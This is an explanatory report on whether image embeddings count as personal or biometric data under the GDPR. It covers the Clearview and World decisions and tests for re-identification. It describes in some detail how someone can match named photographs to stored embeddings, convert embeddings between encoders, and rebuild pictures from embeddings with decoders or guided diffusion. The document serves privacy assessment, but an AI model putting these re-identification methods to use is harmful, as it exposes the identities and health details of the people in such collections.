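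The loss of detail is a weaker argument, because an encoder can discard most of a picture and still keep what distinguishes one person from another, as face encoders do. How much of that information a general encoder keeps has to be tested.

### What makes data biometric

An embedding that is personal data may also be biometric data, which can be subject to much stricter rules. Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data, such as facial images and fingerprint data, that result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person.

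A face embedding from ArcFace meets each part of the definition of biometric data. A program computes it from a person's face, and it allows a comparison that distinguishes that person from others. An ordinary photograph of the same face is personal data if the person is identifiable. Under Recital 51, it is biometric data only when someone processes it with a specific technical means that allows unique identification or authentication, so a holiday picture in an album is outside the definition.

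Article 9(1) prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies, such as explicit consent. The controller also needs a legal ground under Article 6. The definition of biometric data in Article 4(14) depends on what the data make possible, while the prohibition also depends on what the controller uses them for, so an embedding can be biometric data without falling under the prohibition.

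### Clearview AI's hash value

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs from the internet and lets its clients search them by face. Matthias Marx, who lives in Germany, complained to the Hamburg data protection authority. A report the company gave him on 18 May 2020 traced pictures of him to several websites. In January 2021 the authority wrote to the company that it considered the "hash value" computed from his face to be biometric data (HmbBfDI, 2021). It regarded the processing as unlawful because the company had neither consent nor another exception under Article 9(2), and it asked the company to delete the value by 12 February 2021.

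The word "hash" is misleading here. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it could not match two different photographs of the same person. Clearview's value has to stay similar across photographs of the same face, so it is effectively a face embedding.

Clearview argued that the GDPR did not apply to it because it only provided a snapshot of pictures available online and so did not monitor anyone's behaviour. HmbBfDI pointed out that the report included an archived photograph from 2012 as well as a more recent entry, so the company evidently kept material over time.

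The letter was a step before a deletion order, although the case is often described as one. *Clearview AI deemed illegal in the EU, but only partial deletion ordered*, published by noyb, the campaign group that supported Marx, has "ordered" in its title but "intended order" in its text. noyb's log of the case shows that the group was still waiting for a decision in February 2022. The letter is good evidence of how the Hamburg authority read Article 4(14), but it doesn't show that a court would accept that reading.

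noyb also criticised the authority for demanding deletion of the hash value but not the photographs. Marx said that almost a year after his complaint, the company didn't even have to delete the pictures that showed him. Owners of picture collections usually face the reverse situation, in which they delete the pictures and want to keep the numbers. The Hamburg letter treated the numbers as unlawful in their own right, whatever happened to the pictures.

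### World's iris codes

World, formerly Worldcoin, is a cryptocurrency and identity project that scans people's eyes to make sure nobody registers twice. The decision against World by BayLDA (2025), the Bavarian authority for private companies, is the most detailed official analysis of a code derived from pictures. BayLDA announced the decision on 19 December 2024, after coordinating it with the other European authorities concerned.

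A camera called the Orb photographs the user's irises. Software filters each image and converts the result into a string of zeros and ones, the iris code. To compare two codes, the system calculates their Hamming distance, the share of positions at which they differ. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ in two of eight positions, so their distance is 0.25. Codes from the same eye should be closer to each other than to anyone else's. If a new user's code is close enough to one already in the database, the system rejects the registration.

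The World foundation argued that the codes were not personal data because it did not link them to names or to the users' World IDs, and because nobody could rebuild an iris from them. It also argued that outsiders couldn't reproduce a code from ordinary photographs, since they had neither its algorithm nor the Orb's high-resolution infrared cameras.

BayLDA replied that neither definition requires the process to be reversible. A code is enough if it distinguishes one person from others. The conversion deliberately discards information so that recognition doesn't depend on the camera angle, but the code still identifies the person. This directly answers the argument from lossy summaries, and it would also apply to face embeddings. It doesn't settle the case of general embeddings, because a DINOv2 embedding, unlike an iris code, isn't designed to be unique to one person.

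The authority based its main argument on what the codes were for. World computed them to find out whether a particular person had already registered, and paid out or refused cryptocurrency accordingly. The authority reasoned that a controller that uses data to distinguish people can't consistently claim that the data don't concern identifiable people. This fits the EDPB's view that identifying someone doesn't require a name.

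The authority also argued that World could match codes to names using sharp enough pictures from social media. This argument is less convincing, because World disputed it on technical grounds and the authority cited no test. The authority's reply about the secret algorithm is stronger. World used a modified version of a standard method, and an approximate copy would be enough for a match. The same reasoning applies to an organisation that slightly adapts a public image encoder and calls the result proprietary.

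BayLDA also rejected the idea that the GDPR's own rules could make identification legally impossible, because the GDPR would then stop applying to the data as a result of applying to them. It counted skilled attackers among those who might identify people, because World held the biometric data of several million people and wanted to register most of the world's population. It added that such attackers need not always count, so the result might be different for a small archive.

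In May 2024 World stopped storing whole codes and instead split each one into two shares, which it gave to two companies. As a simplified example, a program could split the number 7 by choosing a random number, say 52, and storing 52 in one place and −45 in the other. The two add up to 7, but nobody can learn anything about the 7 from either one alone. When a new user registered, each company calculated a partial distance from its own shares and one of them combined the results, so nobody had to reassemble the old codes.

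The authority found that the shares were still personal and biometric data for the World foundation, because both companies had to follow the foundation's instructions and used the same cloud provider, and the system could still recognise every registered person, as intended. The authority left open whether the shares were secure enough. Splitting embeddings may protect them against theft, but on this reasoning it doesn't take them outside the GDPR for a controller who can still use them to recognise people.

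The authority reprimanded World for storing the codes unencrypted. It ordered World to delete codes and shares collected between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024, and to obtain explicit consent for keeping new ones. Users had agreed to have their code compared at registration, but not to have it stored for comparison with later users. The period for deletion starts only when the decision becomes final. According to BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024), the company said it would appeal, and DL News reports that it has done so. World's side says the decision concerns discontinued practices. Damien Kieran, chief privacy officer of World's technology company, Tools for Humanity, says in Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator* that the system now splits each code into three pieces. No court ruling on the appeal is known.

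BayLDA issued its decision about nine months before the CJEU's judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. It called identifiers such as iris codes personal data in themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's view that the same data can be personal for one party and not for another. But BayLDA also wrote that the code is an identifier for an organisation "if and as long as" that organisation can compute the code from a person's iris. This narrower statement fits the later judgment. World met the condition, and a controller that keeps face embeddings and the encoder that produced them would also meet it.

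### General-purpose embeddings and tracking between cameras

The difficult part of applying Article 4(14) to embeddings from a general encoder such as DINOv2 is deciding whether they allow unique identification. The encoder carries out specific technical processing, and a portrait's embedding depends at least partly on the person's face. If tests show that the embeddings can pick out the right person from thousands, there is a good case that they are biometric data, even if nobody uses them that way. If they mix up people with similar hair and clothes, they don't meet the definition.

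Whether the prohibition in Article 9 applies also depends on what the controller does with the embeddings. A museum that uses them to remove duplicate files is not identifying anyone, but it is if a curator uploads a portrait to find every other picture of the same woman. A similar distinction applies to the police office in Baden-Württemberg. Finding forged licences with the same layout doesn't require recognising anyone, but finding the same face under different names does. Police processing of this kind falls under Article 10 of *Directive (EU) 2016/680*, which has its own conditions for biometric data.

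The purpose condition in Article 9 applies only to biometric data. The prohibition also covers health data and data that reveal, for example, ethnic origin or religious belief, whether or not the controller wants to identify anyone. If the people in a set of hospital images are identifiable, the embeddings may be health data even if they are useless for recognising a face.

World had argued that it only sorted people into new and existing users. EU law does treat biometric categorisation, such as sorting people by age or hair colour, differently from identification. For BayLDA, the main difference is that categorisation stores no reference templates for later comparison. That test alone would be too broad for pictures, because every vector store keeps embeddings for later comparison. More usefully, BayLDA also explains that identification relies on characteristics that distinguish one person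 from everyone else, whereas categorisation draws conclusions from features that many people share. A search for duplicate pictures doesn't need to do either, because it compares pictures.

The law is less clear on authentication, where a system compares a person with a single stored template, for example at an office door. BayLDA cites a Council document from the GDPR negotiations, according to which Article 9 would not cover "simple authentication". It also quotes EDPB guidelines on facial recognition by the police, which treat both authentication and identification as processing of special categories of data. World compared each new user with the whole database, so BayLDA didn't have to resolve the conflict. A controller who checks faces against single templates would be safer following the EDPB.

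Some encoders learn to recognise the same person on different cameras, which engineers call person re-identification. The system needn't find out anyone's name. BayLDA describes cameras on a busy square that repeatedly compute a template of each person and compare it with the others, to track anyone who commits an assault through the crowd. BayLDA considers this unique identification. The EDPB guidelines likewise count following a person through a crowd as unique identification, even if the system doesn't learn their civil identity. In another of their examples, a shop recognises returning customers by their faces to show them personalised advertising. Article 9 applies even though the shop doesn't know their names, and it also protects passers-by who are not yet in the database.

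These examples concern faces or biometric templates. A tracking encoder may rely largely on things like a red coat or a rucksack, which are not physical or behavioural characteristics. An operator can test this by filming the same people in different clothes. If the embeddings still match, they record something about the person's body or movement, and there is a strong case that Article 9 applies. If they no longer match, they may not be biometric data. They are still personal data while the system is following someone, because it distinguishes that person from everyone else on the square.

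## Testing whether an embedding can be matched to a person or reveal facts about them

Whether an embedding is biometric data, or personal data at all, depends mostly on what someone can learn from it. The EDPB proposes three criteria for testing this, called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. It treats a collection that meets all three as anonymous. A collection that fails one may still be anonymous, but the controller has to find out whether the failure lets anyone single out a person.

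The criteria apply to records. A record is everything in the collection that the holder knows is about the same person. For example, five embeddings filed under one patient number form a single record, together with any dates and diagnoses stored with them.

### Nearly every embedding is unique

A collection meets No Record Isolation if no combination of values in it is unique to one person. A controller can check this without outside information, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB's example, which appears in PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026), is a table of five patients with their sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis, which fails because every row is different.

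Embeddings fail by a much wider margin. Keeping only the sign, plus or minus, of each of the 1,536 numbers in a large DINOv2 embedding would still allow 2 to the power of 1,536 patterns, a number with 463 digits. The encoder doesn't use all these patterns equally, and similar pictures get similar ones. But in practice only copies of the same picture produce identical full embeddings, and even two photographs of the same person taken a second apart will normally have different ones.

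Unique records can still be anonymous. In another of the EDPB's examples, a cinema survey has thirty free-text questions, so almost every set of answers is unique. But nothing in the answers identifies a customer, and the customers haven't given the same answers anywhere else. Embeddings could also be anonymous if nobody had anything to compare them with, but most people's faces appear on identity documents, staff pages or social media. A controller can assume that its embeddings fail the isolation criterion and concentrate on the other two.

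### Matching an embedding to a named photograph

A collection fails the No Linkage criterion if someone can connect one of its records to a record in another dataset that relates to the same person "with certainty or high likelihood", in Stephenson Harwood's summary. In the EDPB's example, a board game shop strips the names from its purchase records, but its customers list the games they own on a public website, so someone can match customers to their purchases by comparing the two. The connection can be probabilistic, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes. This covers nearest-neighbour search, which only ranks records by similarity.

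For embeddings, the other dataset can be a single photograph. Someone downloads a portrait from a company's staff page, crops and resizes it as the collection's owner did, runs it through the same encoder and looks for the nearest stored embedding. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, they conclude that the stored embedding was made from a picture of the person on the staff page. They can then link that person's name to any date or diagnosis stored with the embedding, without rebuilding a picture.

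An embedding is easiest to match to a person when whoever is trying has the same picture. The encoder produces the same numbers for both copies, so their similarity is 1, or close to 1 if one copy has been slightly resized or compressed. This works even with an encoder that is poor at recognising faces. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, list finding reused portraits and near-duplicates among the ordinary uses of general encoders. If a clinic deletes its patients' photographs but keeps the embeddings, anyone who obtains the embeddings can match them to copies the patients have posted online. A controller that tests only with different photographs of the same people will miss this risk.

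Matching a different photograph of the same person is harder. George and colleagues, who work at the identity-verification company Persona, tested this on celebrity portraits from the public dataset CelebA, with 20 pictures per person. They used 320 people to train a small add-on that reweights the numbers in an embedding so that pictures of the same person come out closer together. They used 80 other people to set a threshold meant to let through only 1 in 10,000 pairs of pictures of different people. Then they counted how many same-person pairs from a further 80 people passed.

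On the celebrity portraits, 4.5% to 5.7% of the genuine pairs passed with DINOv2, depending on how many pictures of each person the add-on had learned from. The share was 16.4% to 19.8% with CLIP and about 94% with ArcFace. On a second dataset, VGGFace2, it fell to 71–80% with ArcFace, 3.5–14.1% with CLIP and 1.5–5% with DINOv2. Replacing the add-on with a small neural network raised the share for CLIP to as much as 26.9% on the celebrity portraits but didn't help with DINOv2.

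The gap between face encoders and general ones is large enough to be credible, but the exact figures are less reliable. The celebrity test had only about 6,400 pairs of different people, so a single false match gives a rate of about 1 in 6,400, and the test can't confirm a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. In a separate run with apparently the same set-up, CLIP scored 7.3%, compared with 19.8% in the main results.

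George and colleagues also looked at what makes two embeddings similar. They compared a portrait with a copy that had another person's face swapped in, and with a real photograph of the first person somewhere else. With the general encoders, very little visible background was enough to make the face-swapped copy the closer match. With the face encoders, the real photograph stayed closer even when much more background was visible.

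This is reassuring for portraits taken in different places, but less so for photographs from one occasion. If a school deletes its portraits and a parent still has a snapshot from the same afternoon, the child's clothes, the light and the backdrop may all match those in the deleted portrait. The backdrop alone would only identify the class, but an unusual jumper could identify the child.

Technical traces can have a similar effect. Ramos (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied 47 encoders and gives an example in which the similarity of two pictures depends on their JPEG quality (how much detail the compression keeps) as well as on what they show. A test that matches photographs from the same scanner may therefore overstate how well matching would work against pictures from the web. A controller should test both cases, because an insider may well have pictures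 from the same scanner.

### How many false matches to expect

The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that a system wrongly treats as the same person. Multiplying it by the number of records searched gives the expected number of false matches. At a rate of one in a million, a search of 100,000 records produces an average of 0.1 false matches, so roughly one search in ten returns a stranger. A search of 10 million records produces an average of 10, so the right person, if found, is one of about eleven candidates. George and colleagues say face recognition usually operates at false match rates between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

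The reliability of a match also depends on how often the search finds the right person. Suppose a store holds one embedding for each of 1,000 people, including the person in the named photograph. If DINOv2 finds that person 5% of the time at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a search produces on average 0.05 correct matches and 0.1 false ones, so one match in three is correct. The table repeats this calculation for other store sizes and encoders, using George and colleagues' results for the celebrity portraits, rounded to 5% for DINOv2, 18% for CLIP and 94% for ArcFace.

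| People in the store | False matches per search | Matches that are right, DINOv2 | Matches that are right, CLIP | Matches that are right, ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 33% | 64% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5% | 15% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |

A small store of embeddings is more worrying. If a firm keeps a DINOv2 embedding of each of its 100 employees, and their portraits are also on the intranet, someone who searches with all 100 portraits can expect about five correct matches and one wrong one. The other employees are not identified, but anonymity has to hold for everyone in a collection.

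To identify someone, the searcher also has to be able to tell which result is right. The EDPB gives the example of someone who infers the salaries of a big organisation's staff and gets one right but can't tell which, so nobody is identified. The situation looks much the same for DINOv2 matches in a store of 100,000, where one in 200 is right, but not for the small firm, where five out of six are right.

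A searcher can get better odds than the table shows by using a stricter threshold, as operators of large face recognition systems do. If ArcFace still found 80% of people (an assumed figure) at a false match rate of one in a million, 89% of matches in a store of 100,000 would be right, instead of 9%. The searcher can also use notes stored with the embeddings. If each entry has a date and a clinic, and the searcher knows when and where the person had treatment, perhaps 100 of the 100,000 entries remain, and the odds match those in the table's top row.

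The searcher is less likely to be right if the person may not be in the store at all. With a one in ten chance that they are, the 90% for ArcFace in a store of 1,000 drops to 48%. In an EDPB example, a research institute relies on people not knowing who is in its patient table. Anyone who knew that certain people were in the table could link its data to them, but the institute concludes that nobody with that knowledge is likely to get the table. The argument is weaker for face embeddings, because a match at a strict enough threshold is itself good evidence that the person is in the store.

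All these figures assume that any two people are equally easy to tell apart. Brothers are harder to tell apart than strangers, and a collection of people of similar age and background will probably produce more false matches than a mixed one. It is therefore worth testing on many people who resemble those in the actual collection. Eighty people with one photograph each make only 3,160 pairs of different people, while 3,000 people make about 4.5 million. By a common statistical rule of thumb, finding no false match in 3 million independent comparisons supports a rate below one in a million with 95% confidence. Pairs that share a person aren't fully independent, so the test needs somewhat more comparisons than that.

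### Inferring facts about a person

A collection fails No Inference if someone can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from it. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if it relies on the collection, couldn't have come from general knowledge or from data about the population at large, and could affect that person's rights and interests.

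Sex, age and visible illness are the obvious things to look for in a picture's embedding. To estimate age, someone could take 5,000 public photographs of people whose ages are known, compute their embeddings with the same encoder, and find the weighted sum of each embedding's 1,536 numbers that best predicts age. The same formula then gives an age estimate for every stored embedding. This can work even if none of the people in the store are among the 5,000 and the encoder wasn't trained to recognise age. A controller that still knows its subjects' ages can run the same procedure and check whether the estimates are more accurate than guessing the average age for everyone.

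George and colleagues leave sensitive attributes other than identity to future work, so DINOv2's low scores in their test don't show that its embeddings hide age or illness. An encoder may be unable to tell two elderly men apart and still give both of them embeddings close to those of other elderly men. Medical detail can also survive, since the polyp researchers who described DINOv2's use of background patches outline growths in bowel images using features from such encoders.

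An estimate such as "entry 8,812 is a woman of about sixty" isn't specific until someone can tell who entry 8,812 is. A photograph can reveal this by linking the entry to a name, and so can inferred facts that together fit only one person. The EDPB's example is an app whose owner removes the names from its users' location tracks. The tracks still show where each user sleeps and works, and anyone can add those addresses to the record. With embeddings, a wheelchair, an approximate age and the name of a village clinic stored beside the entry might be enough to identify someone.

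The EDPB suggests testing whether a conclusion relies on a person's own data by producing the data twice, with and without that person's records, and comparing the results. This is unusually easy for a store of embeddings because the encoder computes each embedding from its own picture alone, so deleting one entry leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose a skin clinic stores an embedding that matches a photograph of Ms Weber, and a classifier applied to it indicates psoriasis. Deleting this embedding removes the conclusion, so the conclusion came from her data and the store fails the criterion. If the embeddings show only that psoriasis is more common among the clinic's older patients, a doctor could reach the same conclusion about Ms Weber with or without her embedding. The EDPB treats that as general knowledge, like a bank's finding that people with certain characteristics often default on loans,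 which the bank then applies to a new customer.

A search can reveal a fact about a person even when it can't identify which entry is theirs. The EDPB points to cases in which a person could match several records and nearly all of those records have the same value. If the twenty embeddings nearest to a named photograph all have the same diagnosis attached, a searcher who knows that the person was a patient learns the diagnosis without knowing which entry is the right one. This is quite likely in a medical collection, since a visible condition helps make two pictures similar. The DINOv2 results in the table therefore don't show that a store is safe if it keeps diagnoses beside the embeddings.

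### When the holder doesn't have the encoder

All these methods need new embeddings that are comparable with the stored ones. Two encoders turn the same picture into unrelated lists of numbers, often of different lengths, so comparing a CLIP embedding directly with a DINOv2 embedding is meaningless. But someone who has a number of pictures and their stored embeddings can try to work out a conversion from one encoder's numbers to the other's, which is called alignment.

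Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied the search system in DOKIQ, tested alignment in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* with a method they call SLImE. The attacker runs each known picture through their own encoder, then finds the table of weights *W* that best turns the stored embeddings of those pictures into the attacker's own. If the rows of *V* are the stored embeddings of the known pictures and the rows of *A* are the attacker's, the least-squares solution is *W* = (*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ*A*.

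For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers. One known picture has the stored embedding (1, 0), and the attacker's encoder gives it (0, 1). Another has the stored embedding (0, 1), and the attacker's encoder gives it (−1, 0). The attacker can then convert a stored embedding by multiplying its first number by (0, 1) and its second by (−1, 0), then adding the results. An unknown picture's stored embedding (3, 4) becomes 3 × (0, 1) + 4 × (−1, 0) = (−4, 3), which the attacker can compare with embeddings from their own encoder.

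Chen, Xu and colleagues converted embeddings from four encoders to match those of a local encoder, a version of CLIP that belongs to the image generator Kandinsky 2.2. The four were Google's Gemini embedding service (1,408 numbers per picture), Cohere's (1,536), and the openly available Nomic and CLIP (768 each). They trained a search tool on top of the local encoder to find short tags, such as "kitchen table", that fit an embedding, using about 122,000 captioned everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, turned the ten best tags into a description. They tested the method on 500 other COCO photographs.

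With 10,000 known pictures for the alignment, the descriptions scored nearly 50 out of 100 on ROUGE-L when compared with descriptions that the same language model had written from the correct tags. ROUGE-L measures how far two texts share the same words in the same order. Against captions written by people, the descriptions scored only 10 to 30, although descriptions based on the correct tags would have scored just 54. The tags themselves seldom matched exactly, and their F1 score, which combines accuracy and completeness on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed below 0.25. It rose to as much as 0.8 when any of the 50 most similar tags counted as correct, but that figure used the tags that the attacker's own encoder gave for the original picture as the reference, so it measures how well the conversion works rather than whether the tags are true.

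Chen, Xu and colleagues gave the tags, descriptions and rough pictures generated from the converted embeddings to models that can interpret images. The models identified the type of scene best, with F1 scores of about 0.75 to 0.88, but were unreliable on finer detail. For a photograph of a kitchen and dining area, the converted Gemini embedding led to "kitchen table", "open kitchen" and "counter space", all reasonable. The model then listed a potted plant and a stove, neither of which it had found in the original photograph, and missed the refrigerator, the microwave and the sofa.

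On 500 photographs from another dataset, half of them showing less familiar subjects, the descriptions scored 35 to 39 against human captions for the familiar subjects and 32 to 36 for the others. So the conversion still works on new material. These scores are higher than those on COCO, the dataset that the search tool had learned from, which suggests that scores on the two datasets aren't directly comparable.

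#### How many known pictures an attacker needs

The mathematics of the method doesn't support Chen, Xu and colleagues' conclusion that embeddings are vulnerable even if a single known picture leaks. They base it on a ROUGE-L score above 20, reached with one known picture. With only one, the conversion can only return that picture's own embedding, made longer or shorter. Cosine similarity ignores length, so every stored embedding would lead to the same tags, or to their opposite if the sign flips. A score of 20 must then come from words that many captions share, and is better read as the score an attacker would get without knowing anything about the picture.

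With ten known pictures, an attacker can produce only mixtures of ten embeddings. To determine the conversion completely, they need at least as many known pictures as there are numbers in each stored embedding, which is 768 for CLIP and Nomic, 1,408 for Gemini and 1,536 for Cohere. More pictures help average out errors, and the results improved steadily up to 10,000 pictures. An ordinary laptop can solve the equation in seconds, so the hard part is getting the known pictures.

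Alignment is unnecessary for a commercial encoder such as Cohere's, because anyone with an account can embed the named photograph and compare the result directly with the stored embeddings. Alignment matters mainly when an organisation has trained its own encoder and keeps it secret. The known pictures it requires could come from a sample the organisation has published with its embeddings, or from a former employee's backup that still shows which picture belongs to which entry. If the organisation's search tool accepts uploads, anyone with access to it can search with a named photograph without having the encoder or a copy of the store.

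The university described earlier can't use this method because it has no known pictures, though it might still guess a public encoder.

Chen, Xu and colleagues didn't test whether alignment can identify people. There is some reason to doubt that it can for general encoders, because converting an embedding can't add detail that the embedding lacks. George and colleagues' add-on is a similar conversion, trained specifically to bring out identity, and it got DINOv2 to only about 5%. Face embeddings are more exposed, because two face encoders both record what distinguishes one face from another, and a conversion between them could plausibly preserve that. An organisation that relies on a secret face encoder can test this by aligning its embeddings with ArcFace's on a few thousand of its own pictures, then searching for the people in the rest.

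## Testing whether a picture can be rebuilt from a general image embedding

Linkage works only if the searcher has a photograph of the right person, whereas inversion does not require one. Someone who rebuilds a recognisable portrait can show it to people who might know the subject or upload it to a face search engine. If the picture was of an identity document, they may not need the portrait if the printed name is legible in the reconstruction. A controller that has deleted its pictures therefore has to test for inversion even if it knows of no other photographs of the people in them.

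Researchers have inverted embeddings by searching for a picture whose embedding matches the stored one, training a second network to turn embeddings into pictures, or steering an image generator towards a match. How well this works depends heavily on whether the store holds global or patch embeddings. The tests below concern general encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP, so their results may not hold for face encoders.

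### How much an embedding can hold

DINOv2 comes in several sizes. The models that Chen and colleagues trained for their study of DOKIQ use the ViT-L size, which produces 1,024 numbers for a whole 224-by-224-pixel picture and another 1,024 for each of its 256 squares.

| What the store keeps | Numbers per picture | Compared with the picture's 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|
| Global embedding, ViT-L | 1,024 | 0.7% |
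| Patch embeddings, ViT-L | 262,144 | 174% |
| Patch embeddings, ViT-S (the smallest DINOv2) | 98,304 | 65% |

Computers usually store each number of an embedding in four bytes and each pixel value in one. At these sizes, the global embedding takes up about 1/37 as much space as the uncompressed picture, and the ViT-L patch embeddings take up seven times as much.

The count matters because a rebuilt picture has to match every stored number. For tiny changes to a picture, each number in the embedding changes by a weighted sum of the pixel changes. Keeping a global embedding fixed therefore imposes 1,024 conditions on 150,528 pixel values, which leaves at least 149,504 independent ways to alter the picture slightly without noticeably changing the embedding. The ViT-L patch embeddings impose 262,144 conditions, more than there are pixel values, so this argument does not show that they protect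 the picture from being rebuilt.

Even global embeddings give weaker protection than the count of 149,504 alterations suggests. Most of those alterations only add speckle, and an attacker who knows what photographs look like can rule them out. It remains uncertain how many realistic pictures share an embedding, and this can't be determined by counting.

A global embedding also mixes information from different parts of the picture. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) explains that the class token collects information from the patches as a weighted average. If two patches contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1) with equal weight, the average is (0.5, 0.5), and it stays the same if they swap contributions. The mixing isn't complete, because each patch's numbers also carry traces of its position. But an attacker with only the average lacks the simplest clue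 to where things were, which patch embeddings would provide.

### Searching for a picture that matches

The search method comes from the paper that Chen and colleagues cite on reversing embeddings, Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014). Mahendran and Vedaldi start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step to minimise

‖Φ(*x*) − Φ₀‖² + λ*R*(*x*)

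Here Φ₀ is the stored embedding, *x* is the candidate picture and Φ(*x*) is the embedding that the encoder computes from it. The first term is small when the two embeddings are close. *R*(*x*) is a penalty for unnatural pictures, and λ sets its weight. Mahendran and Vedaldi used two penalties. One keeps pixel values within their normal range, and the other adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a speckled picture gets a larger penalty than a smooth one.

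Suppose a picture has two pixels, the encoder adds them up, and the stored embedding is 10. Without a penalty, a search starting from (3, 1) raises both pixels equally and stops at (6, 4), which adds up to 10. A penalty for differences between the pixels pulls them together until the picture is (5, 5). This picture is smooth and has the right embedding, but the original may have been (2, 8).

The attacker needs the encoder's weights to know which way to change each pixel, and DINOv2's weights are public. The attacker does not need sample pictures or to train a model.

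In the mid-2010s, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested their method on AlexNet, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They tried to rebuild 100 photographs from the output of each of its 20 processing steps. The earlier, convolutional layers keep separate numbers for different places in the picture, and the photographs rebuilt from them were faithful but increasingly blurred from layer to layer. The later, fully connected layers describe the whole picture in 4,096 numbers and finally in 1,000. The pictures rebuilt from these layers were jumbles of parts that resembled the original's but were not the same. For example, one picture of a flamingo produced several flamingos of different sizes in different places.

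Their error measure compares embeddings rather than pictures. The last layer had the lowest error, 8.5%, but its pictures were among the least faithful. When they weakened the penalty, the embeddings matched even more closely, but the pictures barely resembled natural images. A controller who repeats such a test should therefore judge the rebuilt pictures, because a close match between embeddings is weak evidence that the pictures are faithful.

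### Training a decoder

A decoder is a network that turns an embedding into a picture. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, computed the outputs of AlexNet's layers for the training pictures of ImageNet, a large public photo collection. They trained a separate decoder for each layer to turn those outputs back into the pictures, penalising the squared difference between each original pixel and the decoder's version.

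With that penalty, the decoder's best possible output is the average of all pictures that share the embedding, weighted by how common they are. In the two-pixel example, suppose half the training pictures with a sum of 10 are (2, 8) and half are (8, 2). The decoder will output (5, 5), which matches none of them but has the smallest average error. In real pictures this averaging appears as blur, so the blurred parts show which details the embedding doesn't determine.

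The attacker needs pairs of pictures and embeddings, but not the encoder's weights. They can make the pairs by sending their own pictures to an online service that returns embeddings, or by running a public encoder. The pictures should resemble those they want to rebuild. Training the decoder takes time, but each inversion afterwards is quick. Dosovitskiy and Brox needed about 5 milliseconds per picture, while Mahendran and Vedaldi had reported 6 seconds for their search. At those speeds, inverting a million embeddings would take 83 minutes with the decoder and 69 days with the search.

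The reconstruction error roughly doubled between AlexNet's last convolutional layer and its first fully connected one. Yet even from the final 1,000 numbers, the decoder recovered the colours and rough positions of large objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search produced sharper pictures but lost both at that depth, because it failed to extract information that the numbers still contained.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet and the decoder together, so that AlexNet could learn to keep whatever the decoder needed. The reconstruction error fell sharply for the deeper layers. AlexNet's outputs were therefore long enough to hold much more of the picture than they did when it was trained only to sort photographs into categories. The original training had lost those details because the sorting task doesn't require them.

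Later decoders reduce the blur by using different penalties. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributes the blur to averaging and inverts AlexNet again, with a penalty based on how differently a neural network responds to the original and rebuilt pictures. Current decoders usually add a second network trained to tell rebuilt pictures from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards a single sharp picture.

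### Steering an image generator

A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until a picture remains. Its training has taught it what pictures usually look like, and this knowledge, the generative prior, replaces the crude smoothness penalty. Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, used the openly available generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. At each step, their program

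1. makes a quick estimate of the finished picture from the current noisy version,
2. runs the estimate through the encoder and measures how far its embeddings are from the stored ones,
3. works out which changes to the noisy version would reduce that distance,
4. removes some noise while making those changes, and
5. adds a little noise back and repeats the step several times before moving on.

The distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between each stored list of numbers and the corresponding list from the estimate. If a picture had two squares with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, the distance would be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

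DRAG needs the encoder's weights and a generator, both of which anyone can download. It doesn't need pictures from the collection, but the generator must have been trained on the right kind of picture. In the two-pixel example, a generator trained only on pictures with a dark left pixel and a bright right one might produce (2, 8). That is correct if the original was of that kind, but if the original was (8, 2), the result is wrong and still looks convincing.

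To test whether a phone can safely run the first part of an encoder and send the result to a server that runs the rest, Lei and colleagues inverted the outputs of several layers, including the last. These outputs contain the class token and all the patch embeddings, so the test applies to stores that keep patch embeddings. It used 30 pictures, ten from each of two collections of everyday photographs and one of face portraits.

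The table shows their structural similarity scores (MS-SSIM), where identical pictures score 1. The "plain search" is a later version of Mahendran and Vedaldi's approach with a smoothness penalty. DINOv2 and CLIP both use the medium-sized ViT-B, which has twelve layers.

| Layer inverted | DINOv2, plain search | DINOv2, DRAG | CLIP, plain search | CLIP, DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
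| 6 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 12 (last) | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

The pictures that DRAG rebuilt from the last layer still share most of their structure with the originals. The sample is small, but the gap is wide for both encoders.

Much of the improvement came from the generator. When Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a generator trained only on bedrooms, the score for CLIP's last layer fell from 0.67 to 0.40, almost the same as with the plain search. They present this as evidence that DRAG is robust, since it still beat the other methods at that layer, but only by 0.01. Unusual pictures, such as X-rays or old registry cards, may therefore be harder to rebuild with a general-purpose generator, though an attacker could train one on similar pictures.

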